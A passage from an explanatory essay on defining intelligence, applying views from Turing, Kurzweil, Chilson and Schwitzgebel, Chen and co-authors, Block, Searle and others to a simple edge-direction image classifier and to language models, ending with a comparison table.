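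This is persuasive for the sorter, whose formula completely explains each of its answers, but less so for large networks. Knowing that a network was trained to predict sums isn't enough to determine whether it memorised a table or adds angles. If neuroscientists one day explained every human remark by signals between cells, few people would conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Turing noticed that once somebody describes how a machine could do something, people tend to find the method "rather base".

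### Is recognising patterns a part of intelligence, or all of it?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) that human thought consists of pattern recognition. He estimated that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers. The lowest respond to things like the crossbar of a letter A, those above them to letters and words, and the highest to qualities such as humour. For Kurzweil, the sorter would differ from a mind mainly because it has one recogniser instead of millions in a hierarchy. That difference is very large, but he would not think the sorter also lacks a separate ingredient called "real thinking".

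Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim, more modestly, that recognising things is one part of intelligence. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes very complicated processing, and a definition of intelligence that left out vision would exclude a large part of what most people's minds do.

Critics often argue that an image classifier never had the right concept if changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make its answer absurd. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people just as absurdly, and nobody takes this to show that people lack general intelligence. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines abilities far beyond any person's with errors that hardly any person would make. If so, a single strange error or brilliant result is poor evidence about a system's other abilities.

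The comparison with illusions is limited because the sorter has no second way to check whether the sea is a car. Someone who sees two equal lines as different lengths can measure them and find out that they are equal.

In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do the same with new photographs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this ability doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. Many people would still call a pigeon somewhat intelligent, but probably because of other things it does, such as finding food and avoiding cats.

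#### Moving the goalposts

The title of a 2024 blog post, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, sums up an old complaint that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People regarded chess as one of the highest uses of the intellect until computers mastered it. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, McCarthy reputedly joked that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. If the standard rises every time a machine meets it, no machine can ever qualify. The sorter's task may look trivial today only because programs have been doing it for twenty years.

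People may also change a test of intelligence for a more innocent reason. Chess looked like a good test because people who play it well can usually do many other things that take thought. Programs that could play chess and do nothing else then showed that the test doesn't work for machines. Changing a test for that reason is reasonable, but whoever changes it should say in advance what would convince them next time.

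*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, points out that people didn't call neural networks "AI" in the 1990s and that companies now do so for marketing reasons. A company could probably sell the edge-direction sorter as an AI product today.

### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI has general intelligence, by which they mean the ability to do well in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, they distinguish three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems; and revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They concluded that the best language models had already passed the first two. In a 2025 experiment,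 judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

Chen and his co-authors don't think a system has to be infallible, have a body or choose its own goals to be intelligent. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and the oracle at Delphi spoke only when asked. They say we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking into their heads, and should judge machines the same way. The car-bike sorter still falls short because it is as narrow as a pocket calculator, which they say lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

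The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, objected by citing a lookup table like Block's. He argued that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they produce their answers in much the same way as we do, so knowing that a computer produced the answers is relevant evidence and not a prejudice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that the same behaviour can come from quite different processes. They add that the systems of early 2026 were brittle and inconsistent outside carefully prepared tests.

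#### Facts and words

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and see whether they still disagree about anything.

The dispute about the edge-direction sorter disappears if nobody may use the word "intelligent", because everyone expects the sorter to label ordinary photographs correctly, to fail on tilted ones and to be unable to do anything else.

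The dispute about language models doesn't disappear, because some of it is about facts. One question is whether they can cope with unfamiliar situations, and the answer can differ from one model to the next. It has become harder to argue that they are brittle since GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Another question is how much a model relies on recalling text and how much on general rules. Researchers can investigate this by changing the model's internal values, as they did with the Othello network.

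Other parts seem to be about the word. Chen's group and their critics agree that language models have no bodies and mostly act when asked. They disagree about whether "general intelligence" requires a body or the ability to act unprompted. One reader at Daily Nous noticed that the article first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost everything a human mind can do, then later calls it biased to include the control of movement. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a system may have it in one sense and not in another.

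Block's disagreement with the behaviourists is harder to classify. An experiment can show that a machine looks up its answers, but not whether that should disqualify it from counting as intelligent. The same may be true of Searle's disagreement with his critics, unless, as Searle thought, understanding is a further fact that could be missing from a machine even when everything about its workings and behaviour is known.

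The table shows what each approach implies about the sorter. Several of the approaches were developed for beliefs or understanding rather than for intelligence itself.

| Approach | What counts | The edge-direction sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Passing for a person in open conversation | Fails, which leaves the question open |
| Dennett | Behaviour best predicted from beliefs and desires | No, the formula predicts it better |
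| McCarthy | Beliefs that convey real information about the machine | Two simple beliefs at most |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all environments, simple ones first | Barely above zero |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Using information to achieve goals | A little, in one very narrow task |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | None; very little for the procedure that trained it |
| Block | Sufficiently rich internal processing | Not a lookup table, but almost certainly too simple |
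| Searle | Understanding what the symbols mean | None |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Internal features, facts and rules that connect cases | A trace of the lowest level |
| Chen and co-authors | Doing well in many domains | No general intelligence |
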